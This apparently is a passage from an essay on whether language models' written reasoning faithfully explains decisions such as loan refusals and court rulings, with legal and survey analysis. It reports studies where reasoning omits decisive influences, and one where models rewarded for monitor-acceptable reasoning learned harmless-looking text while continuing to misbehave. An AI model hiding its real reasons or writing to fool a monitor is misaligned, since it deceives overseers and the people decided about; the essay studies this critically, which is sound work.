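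These percentages are less exact than they look. The test treats every switch to the suggested answer as an effect of the hint, but a model may sometimes switch for another reason, in which case there is no influence to admit. This is most likely in the first row, where only 650 of nearly 6,000 answers switched. The results also depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the test by Chen and colleagues, 59% in another study that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's test. Young attributes the higher figure partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of an admission. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%, which still means that the reasoning left out a decisive influence about one time in six.

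A reasoning model usually produces a long working text, then a separate answer for the user. With a rough keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Part of the gap may arise because answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short. Still, a refused applicant would normally see only the final answer, or a letter based on it, so an organisation that wanted to help people challenge its decisions would have to keep and disclose the working text.

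### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. They gave the hint test to three fairly small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed it. They then replaced each failed text with three dots to see whether the model's answer changed. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60% of the time, which shows that in those cases the text had helped produce the original answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

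Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference with less obvious hints, such as a label in the question's data. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

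The figure of 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A person who receives a single explanation would then have an 87% chance of getting one that leaves the professor out.

Whether a reason is incomplete or false also matters less to an applicant than to a researcher. Suppose Nora's file contains a note from a bank employee calling her unreliable. The lender's model refuses her because of the note but writes only about her short time in the job. That text may have contributed to the refusal, but it omits the note, which she most needs to dispute. It might also fall short of European law, since the Court of Justice requires the company to describe the procedure it actually applied.

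A model's written reasoning can omit important causes of its answer even when nobody has planted a hint. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for surprising answers, then edit the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about which numbers a short piece of code could produce. When the agent renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The method also exposed unfaithful reasoning in models that write out their steps.

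The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the effect of such edits. They gave a second agent the conversation, a proposed edit and one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. The tools' output usually included the relevant concepts but almost never showed which one had caused the behaviour. Looking inside the lender's model might therefore not give Nora the true reason either. Rerunning her application without the employee's note would be a more direct test, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at one or two dollars.

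Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This weakens the best argument for trusting a chain of thought, which is that the model needed it to reach its answer.

### Checking the reasons on their merits

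Even unfaithful reasons can give people something to challenge. Suppose Nora's lender sends her a letter written by a language model. The letter says that she has been in her job for 12 months, that the lender requires 24 months for loans above £10,000, and that nothing else in her application makes up for the shortfall.

| Nora's objection | Her evidence | What she needs to know about the model |
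|---|---|---|
| A fact is false | Payslips showing 30 months in the job | Nothing |
| The lender has misapplied a rule | Her application, which was for £8,000 | Nothing |
| A consideration is missing | Six years of rent paid on time | Nothing |
| The real reason was something else, such as her ethnicity | A rerun with only that detail changed | How its answer changes |

Nora can make the first three objections without knowing whether the letter describes how the model reached its decision. The objections would be just as good if an employee had written the letter.

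Nora could also argue that a different rule should decide her case. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, favour systems that present legal reasons as arguments others can defeat. One method represents a past case as a rule supporting each side and a third rule that determines which of the two takes priority. Nora might accept the lender's rule about time in a job but argue that its policy on rent history should take priority.

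Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people also need to know what a system is for and how the organisation uses it before they can decide whether a challenge is worthwhile. If the lender had bought its model to pick out applications for an employee to check, Nora could object that the lender should not have refused her on the model's output alone.

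This approach can fail because disproving a stated reason may not change the decision. If the model had refused Nora because of her name, the lender could correct her employment dates, rerun the application and get another refusal with new, equally plausible reasons. Reading the letters would not reveal this, just as race and gender never appeared in the hiring models' written reasons.

An independent reviewer could prevent this by deciding the case afresh instead of asking the model again. The law could also require the lender to withdraw a refusal if its stated reasons don't hold up. Either rule would help Nora even if the letter were unfaithful. But the second would give the lender a motive to train its model to write letters that are hard to challenge. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The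 models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. A lender that rewarded its model for reasons that survive complaints might likewise get letters that are easier to defend without any change in its decisions.

### Reasons given by judges and officials

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to a reasoned judgment and to see the relevant documents the court holds. Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on what these rights mean for courts that use AI. Human judges' written reasons may also differ from their real ones, but an appeal court generally examines whether the facts and the law support the result, not what went through the judge's mind. A judge who took an instant dislike to someone might still write a sound judgment, and it would probably stand unless there was evidence of bias.

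Barez and colleagues consider whether it is unfair to expect more of models than of people, and give three reasons for expecting more. First, people can check a human account against documents and other evidence, but they often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Such checks can be slow, as they were when officials gave a false account of the Robodebt legal advice. Second, developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to leave its real reasons out of what it writes. Third, researchers may inspect a model's activations, whereas nobody may freely inspect a judge's brain.

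The second reason is the most persuasive. The third depends on tools that can identify the causes of a decision, and the ones Karvonen and colleagues tested could not do this reliably. The first is an argument for better checks, and some checks are easier to run on a model than on a judge. A court could run a model many times on both the original case and a version with the defendant's ethnicity changed, but a judge cannot forget the first version before hearing the second.

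How faithful an explanation must be also depends on why people are allowed to challenge decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish theories that value challenges because they correct errors from theories that value them as a way of respecting people, even if the result doesn't change. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could still help somewhat with correcting errors, since it might lead Nora to a wrong date in her file. But a court that gives someone a convincing story about how it reached a decision, without knowing whether the story is true, is hardly treating them with respect, even though they might feel respected.

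### When explanations discourage appeals

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study of how explanations affect people who have lost a case. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision against them. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

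Participants answered on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, a more emotional kind of confidence, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

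The researchers believe that explanations build trust by making the process seem fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. They see explanations as a way for courts to strengthen their legitimacy. Prajescu and Confalonieri also see a benefit in that people who understand a decision can accept it even when it goes against them.

Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on whether people give up appeals against correct decisions or incorrect ones. The published account describes different explanations but no comparison between correct and incorrect decisions, so we cannot tell from its figures whether the explanations helped people recognise a sound decision or made them more willing to accept any decision. The similar results for the two explanations suggest the second. A general description of how an AI system works gives a person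 almost no information about whether it was right in their case, yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the more specific explanation.

Suppose a court decides against 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and two kinds of explanation each reduce the number of appeals by the same amount.

| | Appeals against the 80 correct decisions | Appeals against the 20 wrong decisions | Total appeals | Wrong decisions left unchallenged |
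|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 | 8 |
| Explanation that helps people judge the decision | 24 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Explanation that only reassures them | 32 | 8 | 40 | 12 |

A court that counted only appeals would see no difference between the two explanations, although the first halves the number of wrong decisions that go unchallenged and the second increases it by half. Surveys of trust might not distinguish them either, just as clinicians' trust in a model did not show whether they relied on it appropriately. The arguments from trust and contestability conflict here, because the reassuring explanation raises trust by persuading people not to appeal.

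The Dublin study does not prove that this happens in real courts. The participants had not lost anything, and someone facing prison or eviction might appeal however respectful the explanation was. Even after an explanation, the average intention to appeal remained above the midpoint of the scale. Cost, deadlines and access to a lawyer could also influence real appeals more than trust does.

A similar experiment could settle part of the question by giving some participants a decision with a serious mistake and others a sound one. A useful explanation would make the first group more likely to appeal and the second less likely. Courts could learn more by having judges review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, then comparing the number of mistakes in those that came with an explanation and those that did not.
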